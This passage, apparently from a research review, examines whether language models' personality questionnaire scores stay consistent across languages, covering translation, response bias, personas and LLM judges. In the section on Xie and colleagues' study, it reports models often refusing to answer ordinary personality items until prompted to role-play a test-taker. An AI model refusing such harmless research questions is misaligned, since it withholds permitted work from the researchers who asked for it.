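p(*x*) = *w* N(*x*; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − *w*) N(*x*; μ₂, σ₂)

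where N is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and *w* is the share of scores that belong to the first one. Romero and colleagues fitted one, two and three curves to each trait in each language. They picked the best by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. Two curves won in 27 of the 45 cases, and one curve and three curves won in nine each. They interpreted the extra curves as sub-personalities that the model had not integrated.

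Ten items can't support that interpretation. Each trait score is the average of two ratings from 1 to 7, which can take only 13 values, so the scores pile up at a few points. If 60 of 80 questionnaires gave 6.0 for a trait and the other 20 gave 6.5, two narrow curves would fit the data far better than one wide curve, even though the groups would differ by only one point on one item. Romero's group acknowledges that some of the statistical models failed to converge for this reason. The analysis also had fewer than 30 questionnaires in each of four languages.

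The analysis also uses a separate curve for each trait, so it cannot show whether the same questionnaires fall into the unusual group on several traits at once, for instance whether those with disagreeable answers also have anxious ones. Researchers would need to show such an overlap to find a second personality.

Their other sign of inconsistency was the gap between a trait's two items after rescoring, which averaged 1.58 points when they expected about zero. But the TIPI's designers accepted low internal consistency to let two items cover a broad trait, so even a perfectly steady respondent would show some gap.

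### Picking out the largest shifts

Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their 21 questionnaires have 777 items in 112 subscales and cover interests, perfectionism and thinking styles as well as personality. They translated the questionnaires by machine, and two researchers checked a sample. The journal version by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) has the same figures.

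When given only the English items, the models often refused to answer. They gave valid answers 70.12% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 49.94% of the time. The researchers therefore told each model to answer as someone taking a psychological test and to draw on its "authentic emotions and thoughts", which raised the average to 90.40%. The instruction also changed the scores, raising some subscales by an average of 3.3% and lowering others by an average of 2.1%. Of the 112 subscales, 26 moved by 4% or more.

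For each subscale they calculated the deviation of a language from English as

deviation = Σ(score in the language − score in English) / (*M* × highest possible score) × 100%

where *M* is the number of items with a valid answer in both languages. On a five-point scale a shift of one point is 20%, so 8.2% is about 0.4 points. Since *M* depends on which items the models refused, two languages may be compared with English on different items.

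In 43 of the 112 subscales, deviations reached between 5% and 20.2%. The largest was for Arabic on God's Love, a subscale outside the Big Five that measures how far a person's self-worth depends on feeling loved by God. Extraversion on the Eysenck questionnaire, an older personality test, rose by 8.2% in Russian. Scores for the emotional side of perfectionism rose by 9.1% in Japanese and 9.0% in Chinese, while optimism fell by 6.4% in Japanese.

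Xie and colleagues call these typical examples, but the Arabic figure is the largest they found. Comparing 112 subscales in seven languages with English gives 784 deviations, and the largest will look large even if all of them are noise. Suppose language had no effect and each deviation varied at random around zero with a standard deviation of 2%. The largest would then be about 6.8% on average, and around nine subscales would have at least one deviation above 5%. With a standard deviation of 3%, the largest would be about 10%, and the number of such subscales would rise to 57, more than the 43 observed. These figures treat the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true because all seven languages are compared with the same English score.

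So the result depends heavily on the amount of noise, and the paper doesn't give the spread between its five runs. The runs probably differ little at temperature zero, but wording causes more variation. The rewording that moved GPT-3.5's extraversion by 0.29 on the BFI would count as 5.8% in this formula, enough to pass the 5% mark without any change of language.

The Arabic result is too large for noise to explain. A related subscale, interest in religious activities, also rose in Arabic, by 6.7%. The Russian extraversion result is less certain, since noise of 3% could produce a shift of that size somewhere among the 784.

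Selecting the largest shifts exaggerates them even when they are real, because a shift is more likely to top the list if noise pushed it upwards. If true shifts have a standard deviation of τ and noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate of a true shift is the observed shift multiplied by τ² / (τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are equal and the observed shift is 8.2%, the expected shift in a repeat of the experiment is 4.1%.

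Averaging over all the subscales would create the opposite problem by hiding large shifts in a few of them. If five of the 112 rose by 20% in Arabic and the others stayed the same, the average shift would be 0.9%. If some rose and others fell, it could be zero. Averaging over models can also hide differences. A mean shift of 8.2% over six models could mean that all six changed by that amount, or that five didn't change and one changed by 49%. A fair report would give the result for every subscale and every model, with the spread between runs.

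### Ranking statements instead of rating them

Li and colleagues used the 120-item IPIP-NEO in two formats. In the rating format, models rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice format, they ranked three statements from three different traits from most to least like themselves. A forward-keyed statement scores +1 in first place, 0 in second and −1 in third, and a reverse-keyed one scores the opposite. Because a model can't agree with all three statements, yes-saying can't distort the scores as it does with ratings.

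The researchers also tried to limit the effect of social desirability. They had six models rate how desirable each statement was, from 1 to 10, and grouped only statements rated within two points of each other. They repeated the test with five groupings and presented each group of three statements in all six orders.

In English, the change of format made a large difference. On the rating scale, the averages for forward and rescored reverse items differed by 1 to 2.3 points for five of the six models, and by 4.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B. All six models scored low on extraversion in the forced-choice test, but low to moderate when they rated the statements.

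Four of the models then took the forced-choice test in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, at temperature zero. GPT-4o's scores changed least between languages, followed by DeepSeek-V3's, and GPT-3.5's changed most. The three newer models scored lower on extraversion in Spanish than in the other languages, and lower on neuroticism in Chinese. For every model except GPT-3.5, most of the 30 facets had similar scores across languages.

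The finding about GPT-3.5 need not contradict its steady BFI averages, because the two tests summarise different things. Li's group measured consistency as the share of times a model put two statements in the same order when their positions on the page changed. GPT-3.5 scored 0.858 in English and 0.789 in Arabic, against 0.923 and 0.915 for GPT-4o. A model that ranked at random would score about 0.66, and one that always followed the order on the page would score 0.5. In Arabic, then, GPT-3.5 was only about two-fifths of the way from random to perfectly consistent ranking. Some of its apparent change of character between languages must be unsteady ranking, which an average over 250 prompts would have smoothed away.

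Forced choice has its own weaknesses as evidence that results transfer across languages. Li's group matched the statements for desirability in English and kept the same groupings in translation, so the statements may not be equally desirable in Arabic or Chinese. The points in a group of three forward-keyed statements also add up to zero, so a lower extraversion score in Spanish could mean that the statements about the other traits became more attractive in translation. The translations came from an open-source project with many volunteers, and Li's group acknowledges that nobody had validated them rigorously.

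This experiment comes closest to testing whether models keep their rank order across languages. Li and colleagues report that scores varied less between languages within one model than between models within one language. This suggests that differences between models may hold across languages, as someone choosing a model would hope. But they judged this from charts of the scores, and four models are too few to draw a firm conclusion about rank order.

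### How much a score moves when nothing changes

A shift between languages means little without the variation between repeated runs in a single language. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* supplies a yardstick, with each of three models taking the BFI 20 times. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and a researcher makes *n* runs in each language, the difference between two averages has to exceed about

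1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

before it stands out from the noise at the usual 5% level. For extraversion, on the five-point scale, this gives:

| Model | Standard deviation between runs | Threshold with one run per language | Threshold with five runs per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

GPT-5's scores varied more than three times as much as GPT-3.5's, so newer models don't necessarily give steadier scores. With five runs of GPT-5, a shift of 0.4 points, the size of the Russian extraversion result, would not be distinguishable from ordinary variation. Smaller shifts would be detectable at temperature zero or in an average over six models.

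Noise may also differ by language. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including DeepSeek-V4 and two models from Russian developers. They made three runs at each of up to four temperature settings. They had no English version for comparison, so their results describe stability between runs in Russian but can't establish whether an English score would carry over to Russian.

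Scores on two personality questionnaires, the BFI-2 and the 16PF, were very stable, while scores for anxiety and depression varied most. Part of this difference comes from the measure used, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average score. On a scale from 0 to 100, a standard deviation of 5 gives a coefficient of 100% for a model that averages 5 and 7% for one that averages 70. Answers that deny most symptoms produce a low average, so even small changes in score give a large coefficient.

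However, extraversion and neuroticism scores on the Eysenck Personality Inventory also varied widely. The 8.2% rise in extraversion that Xie and colleagues found in Russian came from a later questionnaire in the same family. The models and questionnaire versions differ, but the single-language study found instability in Russian on a closely related scale, which is another reason to see the spread between runs before accepting Xie and colleagues' result.

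All four multilingual comparisons used models that developers have since replaced. The Russian study used newer models but tested them in only one language.

### Whether the shifts repeat

If a language had a consistent effect on models' personality scores, different studies should find shifts in the same direction. For extraversion, the results are mixed. Scores were highest in Korean in both Huang's and Romero's experiments. Chinese raised extraversion scores in GPT-3.5 but lowered them in GPT-3. GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower in Russian than in English, whereas Xie's six models scored higher. Li's three newer models scored lower in Spanish than in English, but GPT-3's averages in the two languages differed by only 0.1 on a seven-point scale.

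In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4 answered a short Eysenck test as 829 simulated people. Their average extraversion, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.21 in Spanish and 2.26 in English, but 3.23 in Slovak and 3.25 in Turkish. The test measures how GPT-4 portrays assigned people, so it is weak evidence about the model's own default score, but the results show that scores can be close in some languages and about a point higher in others.

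Li and colleagues note that low neuroticism in Chinese matches earlier findings about people, and suggest that models learn cultural characteristics from their training text. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this pattern, because its neuroticism on the BFI was the same in Chinese as in the other languages. The studies used different models, questionnaires and translations, and any of these differences could explain why a result in one study isn't repeated in another.

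The shifts may also occur on particular questions rather than across whole traits. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, studied multiple-choice questions about values in several languages. Every instruction-tuned model that answered consistently showed some language-specific behaviour, but only on certain questions. Value questions aren't personality items, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, how much a trait score changes with language will depend on how many of the sensitive items the questionnaire includes, and two tests of extraversion could give opposite answers about the same model.

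## Separating language from translation and answering habits

When a model's score changes between English and another language, the change can come from the items, from the way the model answers, or from the character it expresses. In the notation used for response bias,

score in the language − score in English = Δθ + (1 − 2*p*)Δ*b* + Δτ + noise

Δθ is the change in the trait the model expresses, Δ*b* is the change in its response bias and *p* is the share of reverse-keyed items. Δτ is the average effect of the translation on the rescored answers. If a language leads the model to answer as it has learned that speakers of that language would, this cultural effect is part of Δθ. Translated questionnaires measure only the combined effect of these terms. Some experiments vary one term by itself, but most of them measure politics, moral judgement or advice rather than personality.

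### A second translation

A simple way to check a translation is to repeat the test with a second one. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) does this with the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. The questionnaire measures political opinions, but as in a personality test, the model rates its agreement with one statement at a time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large took the official English, Spanish and French versions four times each.

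The scores changed with the language, but not in a consistent direction. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 units further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 units further left. Depending on the axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in Spanish or French from their order in English. Some of these reversals mean little because the two models were almost tied in English.

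The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French versions with machine translations from DeepL, which changed the wording of 55 of the 62 Spanish statements. The new shifts from English closely matched the original ones, with correlations of 0.94 (economic) and 0.96 (social) for Spanish and above 0.98 on both axes for French. Thirteen of the original shifts had persisted when the researchers resampled the questions, and twelve of those also persisted under resampling with the new translations. Flaws in the official translations therefore can't explain the overall pattern.

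The correlations look stronger than they are, because each is calculated from five points, one per model, and GPT-3.5 lies far from the rest. Without GPT-3.5, the economic correlations fall to about 0.79 for Spanish and 0.85 for French, while the social ones stay at 0.97 and 0.94.

Rewording the statements changed the results more than retranslating them did. Levy Yeyati and colleagues paraphrased all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5's shift of 2.1 units to the right in Spanish disappeared, and the other four models now moved clearly to the left in Spanish, which only Mistral Large had done before. Rewording the English statements alone moved four models by 0.9 to 2.5 units on the economic axis, as much as many of the language shifts. A second political questionnaire also produced language differences, but in different models. Language therefore made a difference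 in every check, but the size and direction of a particular model's shift often changed.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison with an actual personality test in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4o a 24-question Eysenck questionnaire 100 times in each of six languages, always with English instructions. Each trait has six yes/no questions, so scores run from 0 to 6. They used versions that psychologists had adapted and tested in each language, and then versions from Google Translate.

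| Language | Extraversion, validated | Extraversion, machine | Neuroticism, validated | Neuroticism, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.05 | – | 3.11 | – |
| Hebrew | 3.12 | 3.35 | 2.70 | 1.29 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 4.18 | 4.17 | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Slovak | 4.45 | 4.15 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Spanish | 3.61 | 4.60 | 2.79 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.81 | 3.74 | 1.19 | 1.75 |

Amidei and colleagues conclude that the differences in extraversion and neuroticism may come more from the language than from the translation. The extraversion scores in Portuguese, Slovak and Turkish support this conclusion, because they are well above the English score on both the validated version and the machine translation. The neuroticism scores don't support it, because they differ too much between versions. In Spanish, for example, neuroticism was 0.3 points below English on the validated version and 2.0 points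 below on the machine translation. Across the five languages, the correlation between the two versions' scores is −0.09 for neuroticism and 0.50 for extraversion. Half of the 20 comparisons between versions, which also covered the questionnaire's psychoticism and lie scales, showed a significant difference.

With so few items, a change in any one of them has a larger effect on the score, as in GPT-3's ten-item test. Even so, these figures are a reason for caution about the multilingual personality studies that relied on machine translation.

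### What a yes refers to

Even a perfect translation would not remove a model's answering habits. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang and colleagues found that models lean towards "no" by amounts that depend on both the model and the language. The paper also shows how to separate this habit from the model's underlying judgement.

The experiment used up to 105 short stories (45 in Korean and French) about acts that ranged from acceptable to clearly wrong. The researchers asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right, and they varied the form of the question. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), some were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), and others offered both "right" and "wrong" or ended in "or not?" The models answered with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter standing for a complete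 statement. Eight models gave 1.1 million replies in all.

Let *q*₁ be the share of replies that judge an act wrong when the question names "wrong", and *q*₂ the share that judge it wrong when the question names "right". Then

judgement = (*q*₁ + *q*₂) / 2

bias = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / 2

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 60% of the time and "no" to "Was it right?" 80% of the time. Its judgement is 0.70 and its bias is −0.10, a preference for "no". This calculation separates judgement from answering bias, as comparing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items does. With plain questions, the average bias was −0.11.

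A bias of this size would matter on a yes/no personality test. All six neuroticism questions in the Eysenck questionnaire count a "yes" towards the trait, so a bias towards either answer doesn't cancel out. If a model's bias were −0.05 in English and −0.15 in Slovak, its neuroticism score would be 0.6 points lower in Slovak with no change in the trait. Four of the five validated translations in the table above differ from English by about that much or less. The calculation assumes that a bias measured on moral questions carries over to personality questions, which the experiment didn't test. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) used other material and found some models strongly inclined towards "yes" and others towards "no".

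Negative questions cause a separate problem, because languages differ in what "yes" means in reply to them. A Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to "Do you not agree?" normally means "that's right, I don't agree". An English speaker who doesn't agree could answer either "yes" or "no".

Huang's group therefore scored each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to the opening word and once by having an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the whole sentence. On average, the two scores conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. Story-by-story judgements from the opening words correlated at only 0.67 with those from the full sentences, although the full sentences matched the models' free answers to the same stories at 0.94. The models' judgements had hardly changed, so a researcher who scored only the opening word would have reported a change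 that hadn't happened. Native readers of four of the languages agreed with the judge on 95.5% of 400 replies, but no native readers checked the Korean and French replies.

The experiment also offers some of the best evidence that a model keeps a recognisable pattern across languages. Within each language, the researchers subtracted the models' average judgement of each story, leaving only how each model differed from the others. Eight models in six languages gave 48 profiles. When models answered by letter, 39 of the 48 profiles most closely matched the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance.

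With free sentences, the number of matches fell to 15. This may be because free answers were more often unanimous, which leaves fewer shades of judgement to tell models apart. Consistency between languages also varied by model, and was much higher for GPT-6.1 sol than for GPT-6 luna. These results cover only moral judgement, and the pattern was weakest in the format closest to ordinary use, but they show that the differences between models persist across languages.

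### Traits attributed to women and men

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) measures which personality traits a model attributes to women and men, not the model's own personality. The prompt casts the model as a hiring manager who has just hired "Candidate A" and gives only the candidate's sex. The model then rates the candidate on the 100 items of the HEXACO, a validated personality inventory, and the study compares the results with human data.

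Six models did this 400 times for each sex in each of English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese, producing 1.92 million ratings. The English, Korean and Chinese items came from the official version for rating other people. No such version existed in Japanese, so the researchers took the official self-report version and replaced "I" with "she" or "he".

They measured the gap between the sexes with Cohen's *d*:

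*d* = (average for women − average for men) / average standard deviation

The table gives *d* for emotionality, the HEXACO trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The last row gives the gap between women's and men's self-reports in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

| Respondent | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
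| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Claude's gap in Korean is 2.04, five times the human gap in South Korea. Choi and colleagues report that American models generally exaggerate the gap in languages other than English, but much of this exaggeration comes from the human figures used for comparison. GPT-5.2's gap nearly halves from English to Korean, yet it rises from 1.8 to 2.3 times the human figure because the human figure falls even further.

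Comparing the size of *d* between models and people is also risky. The human standard deviation reflects differences between people, while the model's reflects differences between repeated runs of one prompt. A model that answers very consistently can therefore have a very large *d* without a very large difference in its ratings. For example, a gap of 0.3 points gives a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.6, and 1.5 if it is 0.2.

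The item-level results matter more for transfer between languages. For each model, the researchers ranked the 16 emotionality items by the size of the gap and compared the rankings between languages, finding an average correlation of 0.44. Claude's English ranking correlated at 0.83 with its Japanese ranking but only 0.26 with its Korean one, so the items with the largest gaps in English were often not those with the largest gaps in Korean. Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the human gap in Japanese, but only because it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and understated those in fearfulness and anxiety. Correlations based on 16 items are rough, but these suggest that a translation validated on people doesn't guarantee measurement invariance for models.

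### Using a language and imitating its speakers

A researcher could try to study how a model behaves in Korean by prompting it in English to answer as a Korean speaker. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this shortcut in 12 languages, using eight models and 600 questions from an online forum about getting along with other people. They measured the models' advice, which is a kind of behaviour, but didn't compute trait scores.

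In one part of the experiment, the model chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing from them, and redirecting the problem, for example through a mediator or a compromise. Won and Hu compared five ways of asking.

| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| Translated into the other language and back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% |
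| In the other language, told to answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% |
| In the other language, told to answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| In English, as "a native speaker" of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% |

The second row is a control for translation. Translating the question into another language and back made confrontation slightly more common, so translation errors probably don't explain why it became less common in the other languages. The rate drops most, by 5.3 points, between the second row and the third, where the model reads the question in the other language. Answering in that language lowers it by only another 1.3 points. The native-speaker instruction lowered the rate by 1.8 points, about a third of the full effect of 5.3 points.

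The averages hide large differences between languages and models. The models chose confrontation 23.0% of the time when the questions and answers were in Japanese, Korean or Chinese, and 34.1% of the time when they were in German, Dutch or Swedish, the same as in English. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 38.4% of the time in the back-translated condition and 19.3% in the native-language condition, while one of the Gemma models barely changed.

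An LLM judge also rated the tone of the advice by how much attention each answer paid to feelings and relationships. Relative to English, the rating fell by 0.12 standard deviations when models read the question in the other language, by 0.38 when they also answered in it and by 0.59 under the persona. The persona therefore changed tone more than reading and answering in the other language did, but it changed the choice of action less, so no single correction could turn persona results into native-language ones. Part of the 0.38 drop may come from translating the answers back into English before the judge saw them.

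Personas also strongly affect scores on personality questionnaires. In another test by Amidei's group, GPT-4o answered the English Eysenck questionnaire as a native speaker from each of five English-speaking countries. Its extraversion score was 3.05 when the prompt named no country, but ranged from 4.75 for the United Kingdom to 5.97 for Australia. No translated version had produced a score above 4.60. When asked to explain its answers, the model tended to rely on national stereotypes.

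Two further studies make it harder to treat a language as a stand-in for a culture. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave 24 questions on cultural values to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. The model answered in English and Arabic, both with Saudi and American personas and without a persona. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those of the American personas than the Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and question format, so using Arabic alone usually didn't make them more Saudi than American.

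Asseri and Asseri found that, in English, changing the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers by 87% of the published difference between the two countries, but in Arabic by only 62%. They then paired Arabic questions with English persona descriptions, and English questions with Arabic descriptions. The smaller shift occurred mainly with Arabic questions, whichever language described the persona. This suggests that translating a personality test's instructions but leaving its items in English could miss much of the effect of language, although JEV works differently from a chatbot.

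Many languages are also shared by several cultures. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how people in different societies rate everyday behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic survey, and none of the models reproduced the difference between their ratings, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. When the researchers combined each of four societies with each of four survey languages, the extra differences that appeared in languages other than English matched the human data better in two models but not in the other two. The task tests a model's knowledge of other people, so it provides little evidence about the model's own character, but the results show that a model's answers can change with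 the language without accurately reflecting the culture.

### Whether a shift reaches practical judgements

A change in a questionnaire score matters more if the model's decisions change with it. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested whether both changed between English and Chinese in GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. They first gave the models six questionnaires that measure stigma (negative attitudes towards people with mental illness or towards seeking help) rather than personality traits.

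GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese on every measure. On a five-point scale of the shame attached to seeking help, for instance, its average rose from 2.33 to 2.86. Qwen3 also scored higher in Chinese, except on a scale of how the public treats former patients, where it averaged 3.30 in both languages. The size of these shifts is more informative than their statistical significance, because the researchers asked each item 100 times at temperature zero and counted the near-identical answers as separate observations.

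Both models then performed two practical tasks. In the first, they decided whether a conversation contained stigmatising remarks. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 caught 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. The share of flagged conversations that were stigmatising hardly changed between languages. In the second task, the models rated the severity of depression in social media posts. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and of 11 posts in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17.

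The shifts in the practical tasks fit the questionnaire results, since a model with more stigmatising attitudes might notice stigma less often. But they could also have a separate cause, because a stronger tendency to answer "no" in Chinese would also lower the detection rate, and a tendency to choose milder labels would lower the severity ratings. The sizes of the shifts also didn't match, since GPT-4o had the larger questionnaire shift on most scales, while Qwen3 had the larger drop in detection.

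Xu and Hu repeated the practical tasks with a different translation and without telling the model to play a role. The results went in broadly the same direction but varied in size. This is a good reason to check practical judgements in each language, but the study tested only two models, which is too few to establish that a shift in questionnaire answers predicts how much those judgements will change.

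### Bilingual people

People's scores depend on language too. Amidei and colleagues review several studies in which bilinguals took the Big Five Inventory. Spanish–English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish, and lower on neuroticism. Similar differences appeared between people in the United States and Mexico who each answered in their own language. Swedish–English bilinguals also scored higher on extraversion in English.

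In another study, Chinese–English bilinguals answered as if they were native speakers of one language or the other, much as a model does when assigned a persona. They scored the imagined English speaker higher on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and the imagined Chinese speaker higher on neuroticism and conscientiousness.

One explanation is what psychologists call cultural frame switching, in which a person who has absorbed two cultures interprets a situation through the one that the surroundings bring to mind. Language is a strong cue. A model trained on text from many cultures could do something similar, but the evidence is mixed. On the validated Eysenck questionnaires, GPT-4o scored lower on extraversion and higher on neuroticism in English, the opposite of the Spanish–English bilinguals. But the three newer models that ranked statements for Li and colleagues scored lower on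 extraversion in Spanish, as the bilinguals had. The human results also come from translated questionnaires, so wording and answering habits may explain part of them.

A difference in personality scores between languages does not prove that the model or the test is flawed. A bilingual person can be more outgoing in English than in Spanish, and a separate extraversion score for each language would then describe that person more accurately than a single score.

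## Personality expressed in dialogue, in two languages and several situations

Most users form an impression of a model's character from conversation, not from its answers to a questionnaire about itself. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tested whether that impression changes with language. They generated 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese, and had a second model rate the personality one speaker showed. They also varied that speaker's instructions to see whether language matters more in some kinds of conversation than in others.

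### Fifty-four kinds of conversation

GPT-5.2 played both speakers. One of them, the target, received one of six personality instructions. Five each listed adjectives describing a high level of one Big Five trait, such as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" for neuroticism, and the sixth left personality unspecified. The target's role was chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop, or customer in the shop. The target was instructed to be as emotional or as rational as possible, or was given no instruction about style.

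These options make 54 combinations, and the researchers generated 20 dialogues for each combination in each language. Each dialogue had ten turns, with at most 40 words per reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the target from 1 to 5 on each trait, following instructions to choose 3 when the evidence was unclear.

This design separates main effects from interactions. The main effect of style is the average difference it makes across all roles and personalities. In an interaction, that difference depends on something else, such as the role. For example, when the target had the conscientiousness adjectives, the emotional style lowered its conscientiousness rating in casual chat but not in the shop. If the drop were 1.2 points in chat and zero for both the salesperson and the customer, the average drop would be 0.4, which doesn't match any of the three roles.

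The table shows how much of the variation in the English ratings each factor explains. For each trait, the analysis compares dialogues with no specified personality to dialogues with the instruction for that trait. The last column gives the remaining variation, which comes from chance differences between dialogues with identical prompts.

| Trait | Personality | Role | Style | Interactions | Chance |
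|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | 21% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | 19% | 24% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | 8% | 24% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

An instruction to be conscientious explained 7% of the variation in conscientiousness, while style explained 41%. These shares depend on how strong the instructions were, and "as emotional as possible" is a strong one. In one example with no assigned personality, the emotional speaker tells a friend about feeling overwhelmed and lonely, and asks for help getting through the night. In the matching example, the rational speaker ranks work tasks by deadline. A change in the ratings is expected, because the style instruction changed the subject of the conversation as well as its tone.

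### English against Japanese

Nagao and colleagues compared the languages by root mean square error (RMSE). They squared the difference between the English and Japanese averages in each of the 54 combinations, then took the square root of the mean of those squares. They used the same measure to compare Gemini's ratings of the English dialogues with those of a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Trait | English against Japanese, same judge | Gemini against o3-mini, same English dialogues |
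|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The researchers conclude that the results were broadly similar in the two languages and differed noticeably only in certain combinations. The two largest differences were in neuroticism. A chat partner with no assigned personality but an emotional style came across as more neurotic in English than in Japanese, as did a salesperson with the neuroticism adjectives and a rational style.

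The evidence that language mattered *only* in certain combinations is weak, because the analysis of variance did not include language as a factor. RMSE doesn't show this either, since a value of 0.50 could mean a difference of half a point in every combination, or 2.6 points in two of them and none in the other 52. Adding language as a factor would test the claim directly, and 2,160 dialogues should be enough.

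Switching judges changed the scores for openness, conscientiousness and extraversion more than switching languages did. This was true even though both judges rated the same dialogues, while the English and Japanese dialogues also differed by chance. Differences between judges are therefore large enough to matter when interpreting differences between languages.

### Whether the judge reads both languages alike

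Gemini rated both sets of dialogues, using the same English instructions. The difference between the scores therefore has two parts:

Japanese score − English score = change in the dialogue + change in how the judge reads it

A judge that was less sensitive to anxiety in Japanese would produce both of the largest differences. It could also explain why they appeared only in certain combinations. In the English chats with the neuroticism adjectives, the neuroticism score was the maximum of 5 in every style. When the signs of anxiety are that obvious, a less sensitive judge would probably still give a 5. It would give lower scores only where the signs were subtler, as with a rational salesperson.

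The dialogues themselves may also have differed. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found Japanese responses more "formal and polite" than English ones, though that result also came from an LLM judge. A polite salesperson may well seem less anxious.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether language models judge answers consistently across languages. They gave five older models correct answers to the same tasks in several languages, so a consistent judge should have approved them in every language. Agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

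That average can make the judges look worse than they were. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers on one set of reading questions, but its kappa there was only 0.14. Those two figures together mean that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. On summaries, GPT-4o had a much higher kappa of 0.54, but its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. The study shows that judge language can distort scores, but it didn't cover personality ratings, so it doesn't show how much the ratings discussed here were distorted.

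A researcher could separate the two parts of the difference by translating the English dialogues into Japanese and having the same judge rate both versions. If a chat scored 4.0 for neuroticism in English and 3.2 in translation, the drop would come from the judge or the translation, because both versions come from the same dialogue. The persuasion study did a similar check by comparing its judge's scores for the original responses and for their English translations.

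A crossed design, in which every judge rates every dialogue in both languages, would also help. Here o3-mini rated only the English dialogues, so nobody knows whether it would also have found less neuroticism in Japanese. Won and Hu added a second judge to their study of advice in 12 languages, and the two judges agreed on the direction of 12 of 13 effects. But both worked from English translations, so their agreement doesn't show that they would rate text in other languages similarly.

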